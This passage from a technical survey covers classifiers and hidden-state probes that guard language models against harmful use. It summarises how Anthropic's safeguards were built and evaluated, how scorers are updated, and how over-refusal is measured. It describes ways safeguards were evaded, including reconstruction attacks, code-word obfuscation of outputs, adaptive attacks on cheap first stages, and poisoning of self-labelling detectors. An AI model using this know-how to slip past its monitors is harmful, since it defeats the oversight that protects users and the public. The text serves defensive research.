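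A service can also have the model rewrite the flagged part of an answer instead of ending the answer there. The Qwen Team combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with a system called CARE, which holds back 40 tokens, deletes the flagged part and has the model try again up to five times. On harmful test prompts, a judge model rated 85.7% of Qwen3-4B's answers safe, up from 47.5%. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

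### Why Anthropic stopped judging outputs alone

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the prompt and a second for the answer. The answer classifier ran while the model was writing, but did not take the prompt as input. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

In further testing, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past the classifiers. In reconstruction attacks, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through harmless material and has the model put them back together, so the prompt classifier has no plainly harmful request to detect. In output obfuscation attacks, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for example with code words whose meaning is explained only in the prompt. These attacks worked because each classifier checked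 only the prompt or only the output, and neither looked harmful enough on its own.

The exchange classifier first scores the prompt, then scores the answer in batches of tokens, with the prompt as context. This makes code words easier to recognise because the explanation of the code and the coded text are in the same input. It also helps detect scattered requests, because the model often reassembles the pieces in its answer in a way that looks like a cipher.

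The researchers ran the classifier they had trained on prompts, a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, on whole exchanges, without training a new model. This used 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to process the answers.

To compare the systems, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. Eight target questions were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if the answers it obtained to more than five of these questions earned at least half as many rubric points as an unguarded model's answers. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier.

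The rate per query fell by more than half, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. The time needed to find attacks also suggests that the exchange classifier is less vulnerable. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours by the participants' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

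### Adding a cheaper first stage

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then reduced the computation required by using a cascade. A classifier about a third the size of the main one scores every exchange and passes roughly 10% of traffic to the main classifier, now based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which makes the decision. Because the first stage only escalates exchanges, they set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections.

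The new system needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. The updated main classifier and more efficient software accounted for a factor of three of this reduction, and the cascade itself for a factor of about 1.8. The first stage used 77% of the remaining computation because it still had to process everything. Escalating fewer exchanges could therefore save little more, and the obvious next step was to find a first stage that needed less computation.

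Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already compared several methods in 2025. They scored only prompts, looking for requests for help with biological weapons. One method retrains a copy of the main model's last layer and shares all earlier layers with the main model. It appends a question about whether the dialogue contains harmful biological information and the start of a reply, which the retrained layer completes with "harmful" or "not". A second method appends the same question but applies a linear probe to the question's last token.

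The researchers trained the scorers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The table compares the scorers with separate classifiers of various sizes and gives the computation each uses as a percentage of the main model's. Some of these percentages are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps details of its models confidential.

| Scorer | Cost | Accuracy at low false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean over the prompt | 0.1 | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6 |
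| Probe, moving average | 0.1 | Between separate classifiers costing 2 and 9 |
| Probe on an added question | 3 | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | Similar to a separate classifier costing 25 |

Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one. Classifiers with only a few retrained layers also did much worse on familiar data than fully retrained ones with the same test accuracy. A developer who compared designs only on familiar data could therefore reject a good one.

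In a cascade, the cost of handling harmless traffic is

total cost = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second. With a probe costing 0.1%, a second stage as expensive as the main model and f = 5%, the total is 5.1% of the main model's computation. In the experiments, the moving-average probe and the single retrained layer cut the cost of the full-size classifier more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

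As with the Gemini cascade, some of these systems were slightly more accurate than the full-size classifier alone. Suppose the full-size classifier would flag 950 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. If the first stage clears 40 of those harmless prompts and only 5 of those attacks, the cascade flags 945 attacks and 60 harmless prompts. The cascade can be more accurate only when the two stages make different mistakes.

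A two-stage system may also fail against an attacker who adapts, because wording that reliably scores low in the weak first stage never has to get past the strong second stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did not test this. Their attack prompts came from people who were trying to break other models and did not know about the probes. They warn that probes could be less robust under direct attack because the probes are part of the model being attacked.

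### Training a probe that tolerates harmless openings

Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) uses an all-layer probe to score the exchange as the model writes. The probe has to produce a score at every token, but its training examples have only one label per exchange.

The ordinary training method can score harmless openings too high. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless sentences, but only one turns harmful. During the shared opening, the hidden states are identical but the labels differ, so training pushes the score towards 0.5. In a system that stops an answer at the first high score, this would constantly cause false alarms.

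The researchers changed two things. They first averaged the raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, giving z̄_t at token t. They then weighted the penalty at each token:

loss = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

BCE is the logarithmic penalty from earlier sections, y is the label of the exchange (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens s. The temperature τ, set to 1 in the paper, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

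Suppose a short exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −4, −4 and +3. The table compares the weighted penalty with an ordinary average.

| Label of the exchange | Ordinary average | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the ordinary method penalises the probe heavily for its three low scores, even though those scores may be correct if the opening is harmless. The weighted method gives those tokens a combined weight of 0.3%, so they barely affect the penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted method puts almost all the weight on the mistaken +3, which makes the penalty about four times the ordinary one. This suits a streaming system, where one false alarm is enough to cut off a good answer.

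The probe is still penalized if it scores everything in a harmful exchange low. If all four scores were −4, the weights would be equal and the penalty would be 4.02. Training would then raise the scores until at least part of the exchange scored high.

The researchers tested the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract weapons information. They set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small first-stage classifier from the earlier cascade and almost as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The probe did worse with fewer layers, without the smoothing, or without the weighting. Training it on the highest score so far was also less effective, possibly because each update then uses only one position.

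The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A detector can do well on everyday conversations and still flag harmless specialist ones, as in He and colleagues' biology tests.

### Why a probe and a classifier work well together

Averaging two scores helps more when their errors are less correlated. If the errors have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of the average's error is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of one score's error. Averaging therefore removes 25% of the variance when the correlation is 0.5, but only 5% when it is 0.9.

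Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that, on their attack data, the two text classifiers ranked the exchanges more similarly to each other than the probe and the Haiku-based classifier did. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, even though the second pair takes more compute to run. This is probably because the probe uses the hidden states of the model writing the answer, while the classifiers process the text with their own networks. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

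The final system runs the probe on every exchange. If the score crosses a threshold, the Haiku-based classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so a confident classifier can outweigh the probe. This method keeps the probe's score in the decision, whereas in the Gemini cascade only the language model's output determines the result in uncertain cases.

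The table compares Anthropic's four systems, with computation relative to the first.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

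The clearest result is the reduction in computation. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic. In the shadow deployment, the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, and the complete system flagged fewer than one in a hundred of those for refusal.

The evidence on false alarms is more mixed. Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the original 2025 study. The drop is about 32% from the 0.073% that the researchers measured for their own version of the older design. The final system also refuses slightly more than the cascade before it. The rates come from different periods and count all refusals, including any that were correct.

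Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than the cascade of text classifiers, in which participants found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, at most one of the six vulnerabilities would be in the final system about half the time by chance. The systems are also hard to compare because they guarded different Claude models, and because the researchers changed the rewards and four of the eight questions partway through the series.

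The bounty results may understate what skilled attackers can do. With considerable effort and automated tools, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of text classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also report that software bugs sometimes worked as jailbreaks, regardless of how good the classifier was.

### Deployed systems in 2026

Anthropic now uses the same arrangement against cyberattacks in Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. According to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security software, a probe screens hidden states across all traffic and escalates suspicious conversations to a language model trained as a classifier. The system allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Security professionals can apply to have some blocks lifted.

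The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model's classifiers trigger 85% less often than those on Claude Fable, though this figure doesn't measure their accuracy. He links the lower rate to Opus 5's weaker cyber abilities, which give Anthropic less reason to block its answers.

OpenAI has also used two stages, but with a different first check. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, the system on GPT-5 first runs a fast classifier that checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a second classifier, which uses more compute, checks for harm. A topic filter is easier to build than a jailbreak detector and should miss little that is openly about biology. But it also sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second stage, and an attacker can try to disguise the subject.

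*Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, meets the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities after it built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI says its safeguards must robustly protect against malicious users, among other risks. It also restricts access to the most powerful cyber tools, though the broadly released version can help with defensive work, as Campus Technology reports in *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Such restrictions help with dual-use requests, which a text classifier cannot settle alone.

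## Updating the scorer as attacks, models and policies change

A harm scorer can get worse after launch even if its developer doesn't change it. Users send new kinds of harmful text, the underlying model gets an update, or the company changes its definition of harm. Each change makes a different part of the scorer's training data outdated.

| What changed | What is still usable | What the developer needs |
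|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, for example a new style of jailbreak | Old examples, labels and hidden states | New labelled examples |
| The underlying model | Old texts and labels | Hidden states from the new model |
| The definition of harm | Old texts and hidden states | New labels for the affected texts |

A guard model scores only text, so changing the underlying model affects it less, unless the new model's answers look different. A developer who saved the hidden states of old examples can adapt a probe to a new policy by relabelling the examples and refitting, without running the model again.

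### Moving the threshold

The smallest update is to change the threshold and keep the harm direction. The developer scores a new sample of harmless texts and sets the threshold so that an acceptable share of them score above it.

Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If a model update raises every score by 0.5, the same threshold flags 3.4%. Raising the threshold to 2.83 restores both the old false positive rate and the old miss rate, because all scores rose by the same amount. But if a new attack scores lower than ordinary harmless text, no threshold can separate the two.

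### Updating the averages

A scorer based on class averages can take in new examples without the old ones. If n old examples average μ and m new ones average x̄, the combined average is

μ_new = (nμ + m x̄) / (n + m)

The covariance matrix has a similar formula, where Σ describes the old examples and S the new ones:

Σ_new = (nΣ + mS) / (n + m) + nm / (n + m)² × (μ − x̄)(μ − x̄)ᵀ

The last term accounts for the difference between the old and new averages. To give recent examples more weight, a developer can instead use a moving average, which replaces μ with (1 − α)μ + αx for each new example x.

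Suppose harmless hidden states average (0, 0), and 90 harmful ones from old attacks average (2, 2). Ten examples of a new attack then arrive, all at (−3, 3). The table shows how an average old attack and the new attack score along the difference between the harmful and harmless means, with that difference scaled to length 1.

| Update | Harmful average | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
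| None | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0 |
| Combined average | (1.5, 2.1) | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| Moving average, α = 0.1 | (−1.26, 2.65) | 0.95 | 4.00 |

The combined average barely changes, so the new attack still scores low. The moving average adapts to the new attack but cuts the old attack's score by two-thirds.

The covariance changes too, because the gap between the old and new averages adds 2.25 to the variance of the first number among harmful examples. In a method that measures distance from a harmful region, such as TrajGuard, this widens the region, which may then include more harmless text.

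### Adding directions or retraining

Adding a direction to the harm subspace avoids the compromise between old and new attacks. The developer fits a direction d for the new attack, subtracts whatever the existing directions v₁ to v_K already cover, and scales the remainder to length 1:

r = d − (v₁ · d)v₁ − … − (v_K · d)v_K, v_new = r / |r|

In the example, d = (−3, 3) is already at right angles to the old direction, so there is nothing to subtract. The old attack keeps its score of 2.83 on the old direction, and the new attack scores 4.24 on the new one. However, adding directions raises the false positive rate. If a system has five directions and each independently flags 1% of harmless texts, the system flags 4.9% of them, so the developer has to raise the thresholds.

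Retraining a logistic probe is more flexible but requires the old examples. If ℓ is the logarithmic penalty for one example, the developer minimises

(sum of ℓ over old examples + λ × sum of ℓ over new examples) / (n + λm)

With 90 old harmful examples and ten new ones, λ = 9 gives the two groups equal weight. Without this adjustment, the probe can miss the new attack with only a small increase in training loss.

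### Adding reference examples

Some scorers compare each text with stored examples instead of using a fitted direction. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, embed each text as a vector q of length 1. They sort the safe and unsafe training texts into K clusters per class and store the average of each cluster as an "anchor". For each class, the program finds the ten anchors a that are closest to q and computes

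U = −τ log(average of exp((q · a − 1) / τ)), with τ = 0.05

U is small when the text is close to that class's anchors. A harm score is U_safe − U_unsafe, the paper's safety score with the sign reversed.

If the program used only the closest anchor, U would be 1 − q · a. A text with a similarity of 0.9 to the closest unsafe anchor and 0.7 to the closest safe one would score 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Adding a safe anchor with a similarity of 0.95 would lower the score to 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05. One new anchor can therefore reverse a verdict, whether it is a useful correction or a mislabelled attack.

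The table shows how AUROC changed with the number of anchors per class.

| Test set | 30 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, toxicity | 0.941 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.958 |
| XSTest | 0.731 | 0.630 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Using more anchors improved results slightly on ToxicChat but made them considerably worse on XSTest, where harmless prompts share alarming words with harmful ones. This may be because finer anchors preserve the wording of individual prompts, which broad averages blur. A harmless question about killing a computer process may then be very close to an anchor based on a question about killing a person.

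The experiment only indirectly tests the effect of adding examples. The anchors all came from the same training texts, so raising K divided those texts more finely and brought in no new attacks. Raising K also made the score more local, because ten anchors are a third of a set of 30 but a tenth of a set of 100. XSTest probably had only about 100 training prompts per class, which would explain why its AUROC hardly changed after K = 100. The 95% interval at K = 300 is wide, from 0.546 to 0.704. The result is still a good reason to retest on hard negatives after each addition, because an average over easier test sets could hide the loss.

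### Regrouping concepts during training

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE: Temporal Risk Assessment and Concept Editing*, revise their harm scores repeatedly, but only during training. Their system is unrelated to the conversation scorer of the same name by Miah and colleagues. It scores outputs with a codebook of 800 vectors that represent recurring patterns, called concepts, in a model's hidden states, and assigns each token of an answer to the closest concept.

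A concept's harmfulness depends on the labels of the training answers in which it appears. If concept c appears in N_c answers, H_c of them harmful, and r is the harmful share of all answers, its smoothed rate is

p_c = (H_c + 10r) / (N_c + 10)

The smoothing keeps rare concepts from getting extreme values. Suppose r is 0.4. A concept found in five answers, four of them harmful, gets a smoothed rate of 0.53, while one found in 200 answers, 160 of them harmful, gets 0.78. The unsmoothed rate is 0.8 for both. The program calls a concept harmful if its smoothed rate is above r, and rescales the difference between the two to a score between −1 and 1.

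After each full pass through the training data, the program recalculates these groups. It also moves the codebook vectors towards the hidden states assigned to them, using a moving average that keeps 99% of the old value at each update. A penalty discourages assigning tokens of harmful answers to benign concepts, or tokens of safe answers to harmful concepts. The language model itself does not change.

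After training, the system can edit an answer as the model writes it. If a token belongs to a harmful concept, the system rotates the token's hidden state towards a nearby benign concept. In tests on three models and two datasets, this cut attack success from 63–87% to 6–59%. The refusal rate for prompts that originally got safe answers changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. Some of the drop in attack success may come from damaged text, because three of the six settings failed one of the researchers' four quality checks.

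The codebook and groups are fixed before deployment, so none of this updates the scorer afterwards. A developer could recalculate the rates from new labelled answers, but the groups depend on the mix of data. A concept with 100 harmful answers out of 200 is grouped as harmful if r is 0.4 and as benign if r is 0.6. A new batch with an unusually high share of harmful answers could therefore move some concepts from the harmful group to the benign one.

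### When the underlying model changes

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on prompts in two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models without changing the probes. Some updates were quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others were LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute because it trains small added matrices, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

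| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three types) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% |

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of probes for private information lost at least 0.05 in AUROC, compared with 36% of harmfulness probes. The median harmfulness probe lost only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. Probes on outputs may be more fragile than probes on prompts. In a small check, they lost 0.082 in AUROC, compared with 0.030.

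Most of the harm signal remained after the updates, but in a different position. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the loss. Duan also repaired probes without new labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map A that turns each new hidden state h′ into an estimate of the old one. The old probe then scores A h′. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. A repair had to recover only half the loss to count as a success, but the average recovery was much higher. Harmfulness probes returned to AUROCs of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates. The developer needs to keep the old model, or its hidden states for a set of prompts. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) extends this idea to 42 pairs of models, applying one model's probes to hidden states mapped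 from another.

Probes sometimes still work after much heavier training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest prompts to train probes on four base models, which had no chat training. He applied the probes unchanged to the chat versions and to reasoning models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the same base models on about 800,000 examples. The direction between the safe and unsafe averages rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

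The geometry partly explains this. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, rotating the direction by an angle θ multiplies their separation by cos θ, so a 30° rotation keeps 87% of it. If the classes start two standard deviations apart, that rotation lowers AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.89. The probes on the reasoning models did slightly better than this formula predicts.

The two studies may have reached different results because they took hidden states from different places. Duan used the last token of the chat template, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the bare prompt, which fine-tuning may change less than the end of the template. Tsatsos also chose layers that worked well, whereas Duan's results cover six fixed layers.

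A probe's old threshold can stop working even when its AUROC stays stable. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38–68% on the reasoning models. A developer who reuses a probe therefore has to measure its false alarm rate again.

Labels can also transfer between models. Garg and colleagues trained detectors for one model on labelled answers written by another, and F1 stayed within 0.055 of what they got by training on the model's own answers. If this holds more widely, a developer could move an output scorer to a new model without labelling thousands of new answers.

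### Responding to new attacks

A few examples can be enough to block an attack that a developer has already seen, but a scorer tuned to them may be weaker against modified versions. In *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote 1,000 variations for each of six types of jailbreak, and the researchers fine-tuned a guard model on them. They then reset the threshold to keep the original refusal rate. With one real example of each type, this cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and that of modified versions by 93.6%. The modified versions thus kept about 16 times as large a share of their original success rate. Logistic regression on prompt embeddings, the method closest to a probe, lost more of its advantage on the modified versions than fine-tuning did.

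*JailbreaksOverTime* tests jailbreak detection over ten months of 2023, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the first month, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine. They then retrained it every week, using either human labels or the detector's own predictions as labels. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate.

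| Detector | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Smaller fine-tuned model | 93.5 | 94.6 | 99.7 |
| Small classifier on an unchanged 3-billion-parameter model | 96.4 | 95.6 | 99.9 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to probes, because training changed only the final classifier. Retraining it on its own labels gave worse results than not retraining it, which suggests that it was learning its own labelling errors. The largest detector had the same problem when it started from one week of labelled data. Retraining it every two months on its own labels cut detection from 98.0% to 96.3%.

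The good results for self-labelling also depend on jailbreaks changing slowly. About three-quarters of the jailbreaks came from one website's archive, where popular templates recur from day to day. On two kinds of automated attack absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. A separate monitor takes a prompt that produced a harmful answer, replaces the harmful request with ten others, and checks whether the rest of the prompt also makes the model answer those. It caught 51% and 79% on the same two kinds of attack.

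The guardrail company Sangfor has automated most of its updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for clusters of at least 30 conversations unlike anything in the training data. Staff decide whether a cluster shows a new harm. Language models then write about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmless, and the system retrains a guard model. According to the company's figures, an update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

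This process also handles some policy changes. When a bank reported that the guard model had let through requests for help with gambling, the new category needed harmful examples and a clear boundary. For new categories, all the harmless examples are therefore about the same subject, such as advice against gambling, so that the model can't learn to flag text for its topic alone. Adding a category is simpler than changing a definition because the existing labels stay the same. If a company decides to allow something it used to block, the old examples will keep training the scorer to flag it until someone relabels them.

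### Forgetting and bad training data

An update can also weaken detection of old types of harm, as the moving average did in the worked example. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *AdaptiveGuard*, a small prompt classifier that updates itself when a prompt is far from the averages of both its safe and unsafe training examples. After updates on a series of new attacks, its median F1 on the original kinds of prompt was 85%, varying by only about 0.4% across the updates. This is encouraging, but the updates used LoRA on a text classifier, so the result doesn't show how much worse a probe or a growing harm subspace would become at detecting old types of harm.

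Mislabelled examples are a particular danger for systems that find their own training data. A prompt far from the training examples is unusual but not necessarily harmful, so labelling by distance alone would teach the scorer to flag new but innocent uses. Ming and colleagues have a language model check each label against a description of the specific threat, because general instructions about harm do not separate the closest cases.

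If a detector learns from its own verdicts, an attacker could also plant examples by repeatedly sending attacks that score just below the threshold, and the detector would add them to its training data as harmless. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector, so their results provide little evidence about this risk. Sangfor's clustering doesn't remove the risk, because one person can send 30 similar messages, but the staff who review each cluster might notice.

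### Checks before release

The main safeguard is a frozen regression set, a fixed collection of labelled texts that the developer scores before every release and never trains on. The set should include hard negatives, and the developer should report results for each type of harm separately. The developer has to store the texts themselves, because hidden states from an old model cannot be used to test a new one. The set also has to be large, because even if the scorer raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless texts, the developer can only be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below about 0.1%.

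Comparing the scorer's verdicts text by text before and after an update reveals changes that comparing accuracy can miss. If an update corrects ten verdicts and breaks ten others, accuracy stays the same although 20 verdicts have changed. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) recommends this text-by-text comparison after testing how small numerical differences, such as those from a change of batch size, affect probes. These differences changed fewer than one in a thousand verdicts on prompts. During generation, they sometimes changed the model's words and therefore the verdict, and comparing overall accuracy understated this effect by a factor of two to nine.

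Thresholds need version numbers, because a score of 0.7 can mean something different after an update. Each version should record the model, layer, token position, chat template, probe weights and harm policy used with the threshold. The developer can then restore a working combination if an update fails and avoid comparing scores from different versions.

Human reviewers are most useful for confirming new threats and checking examples near the threshold. Duan trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage. A team with limited time could use these predictions to decide what to check first, but Duan warns that they can't replace testing the probes on the updated model.

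## Why harm scores flag harmless text

Because harmful text is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even at a low false positive rate. If a service handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its scorer catches 95% of the harmful ones, it correctly flags 95 exchanges. A false positive rate of 0.01% would add about 100 false alarms.

| False positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
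|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 1.5% | 95 | about 15,000 | 0.6% |

The general formula for the last column is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, R is the share of those that the scorer catches, and F is the false positive rate. For half the flags to be right in this example, F would have to be about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in every 10,500 harmless exchanges.

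The share of live traffic that a system flags is easier to measure than its false positive rate, but that share equals πR + (1 − π)F, which includes correct flags. Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged 0.05% of traffic in its shadow deployment. If that traffic had the same mix as the example, 95 of every 500 flags would be correct and the false positive rate would be about 0.04%. Measuring the actual rate requires someone to check the flagged exchanges.

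### What makes harmless text score high

The most familiar cause is vocabulary. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests of guard models on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model). IBM's Granite guard model flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of prompts with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0 to 3.5%. The groups are small (10.6% is apparently 12 prompts), but several models showed the same pattern.

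ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, flagged none of these prompts, but a model that rarely flags anything also raises few false alarms. When Li and colleagues tested its 2-billion-parameter version on HarmBench, it had an AUROC of 0.34, worse than guessing. They attribute this to ShieldGemma's policy not covering some of the harms in HarmBench, such as phishing and copyright violations.

People who work to prevent a harm study the same materials as people who want to cause it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research, and a request for help producing an unnamed protein whose sequence, given in an attached file, is that of a toxin. Only the harmless request names a toxin, so a scorer that relies on wording is likely to get both wrong.

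Quoting harmful text can also cause a false flag. A moderator might paste a threat into a chat and then ask whether it breaks the forum's rules. The threat's hidden states contain no information about the question that follows, so a rule that takes the highest token score may flag the message even though the question is harmless. The rule may also flag an answer that quotes extremist propaganda before criticising it. Such errors are more likely in long texts, as in the Gemini tests, because more tokens could get a stray high score.

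A scorer can also learn from its training labels to treat a topic as harmful. If every training example about viruses is harmful, the topic predicts the label as well as whether the text helps someone build a weapon. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that a probe on an early layer separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. They had set their probes' thresholds to flag 1% of 805 general instructions, but this rate did not hold for other harmless prompts.

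### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. Researchers use the same tests to check whether chat models refuse such requests and whether scorers flag them. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories, including questions about "killing" a computer process. It also has 200 harmful prompts, so a scorer that flags nothing can't get a good AUROC.

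XSTest is a good test of whether alarming words mislead a scorer, but it is too small to distinguish between similar systems. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model, Arbiter, has a false positive rate of 4.80% on XSTest. That is 12 mistakes on 250 safe prompts, with a 95% interval of about 2.8% to 8.2%. The rate also doesn't predict how often Arbiter would flag ordinary users' prompts, which rarely resemble those in XSTest.

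OR-Bench is newer and much larger, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories. Cui and colleagues used language models to write harmful requests, rewrite them as harmless ones that still sound alarming, and filter out any that still seemed unsafe. The size keeps chance errors small and allows comparisons between categories. But the harmless labels also came from models, so some are disputable, and adding more prompts of the same kind would not correct that.

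OR-Bench found that, among 32 chat models, those that blocked more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. This correlation would also appear if the models were equally good at recognising harm but their developers had chosen different thresholds for refusal, so *BioTIER* (2026) is wrong to treat it as proof that safety training causes lasting over-refusal.

### Results for guard models and probes

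*PGuard* gives the widest recent comparison. The table shows the percentage of items that each system flagged. The last column averages the results for answers to XSTest and OR-Bench prompts. The PGuard rows show the moving-average version on two underlying models.

| Scorer | Reads | XSTest prompts | OR-Bench prompts | Alpaca prompts | WildChat prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 1.1 | 8.6 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
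| YuFeng-XGuard | Text | 7.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Text | 12.9 | 7.7 | 0.4 | 13.0 | 1.6 |
| SIREN | Hidden states | 25.8 | 19.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| NExT-Guard | Hidden states | 18.5 | 16.2 | 0.2 | 5.4 | 44.1 |
| PGuard, Qwen3-8B | Hidden states | 10.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| PGuard, Qwen3.5-9B | Hidden states | 14.5 | 12.8 | 0.4 | 7.1 | 4.2 |

The system with the lowest over-refusal rate differs between the two benchmarks. WildGuard has the lowest rate on XSTest and YuFeng-XGuard the lowest on OR-Bench, and each does much worse on the other set. Changing the underlying model raised PGuard's rate on OR-Bench from 2.2% to 12.8%. A developer who tested a method with only one benchmark and one underlying model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about it.

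Most of these differences disappear on Alpaca's everyday instructions, where every system except SIREN flagged fewer than 1% of the instructions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly reports almost no refusals from its linear-probe method on seven ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics and programming. These results suggest that such systems will rarely flag or refuse harmless requests for help with homework or code, but they provide little information about requests from nurses or security researchers.

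The WildChat column is best read as a flag rate, because some of the flagged users may have been asking for something harmful, even though *PGuard* treats WildChat's conversations as harmless. The researchers also ran Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict mode, which raised its figures.

Most guard models raised fewer false alarms on answers than on prompts. This makes sense, because an answer about killing a computer process leaves little doubt about what the question meant. On answers, the scorers based on hidden states did worse than the guard models in the table, possibly because an answer's hidden states still carry information about the alarming prompt.

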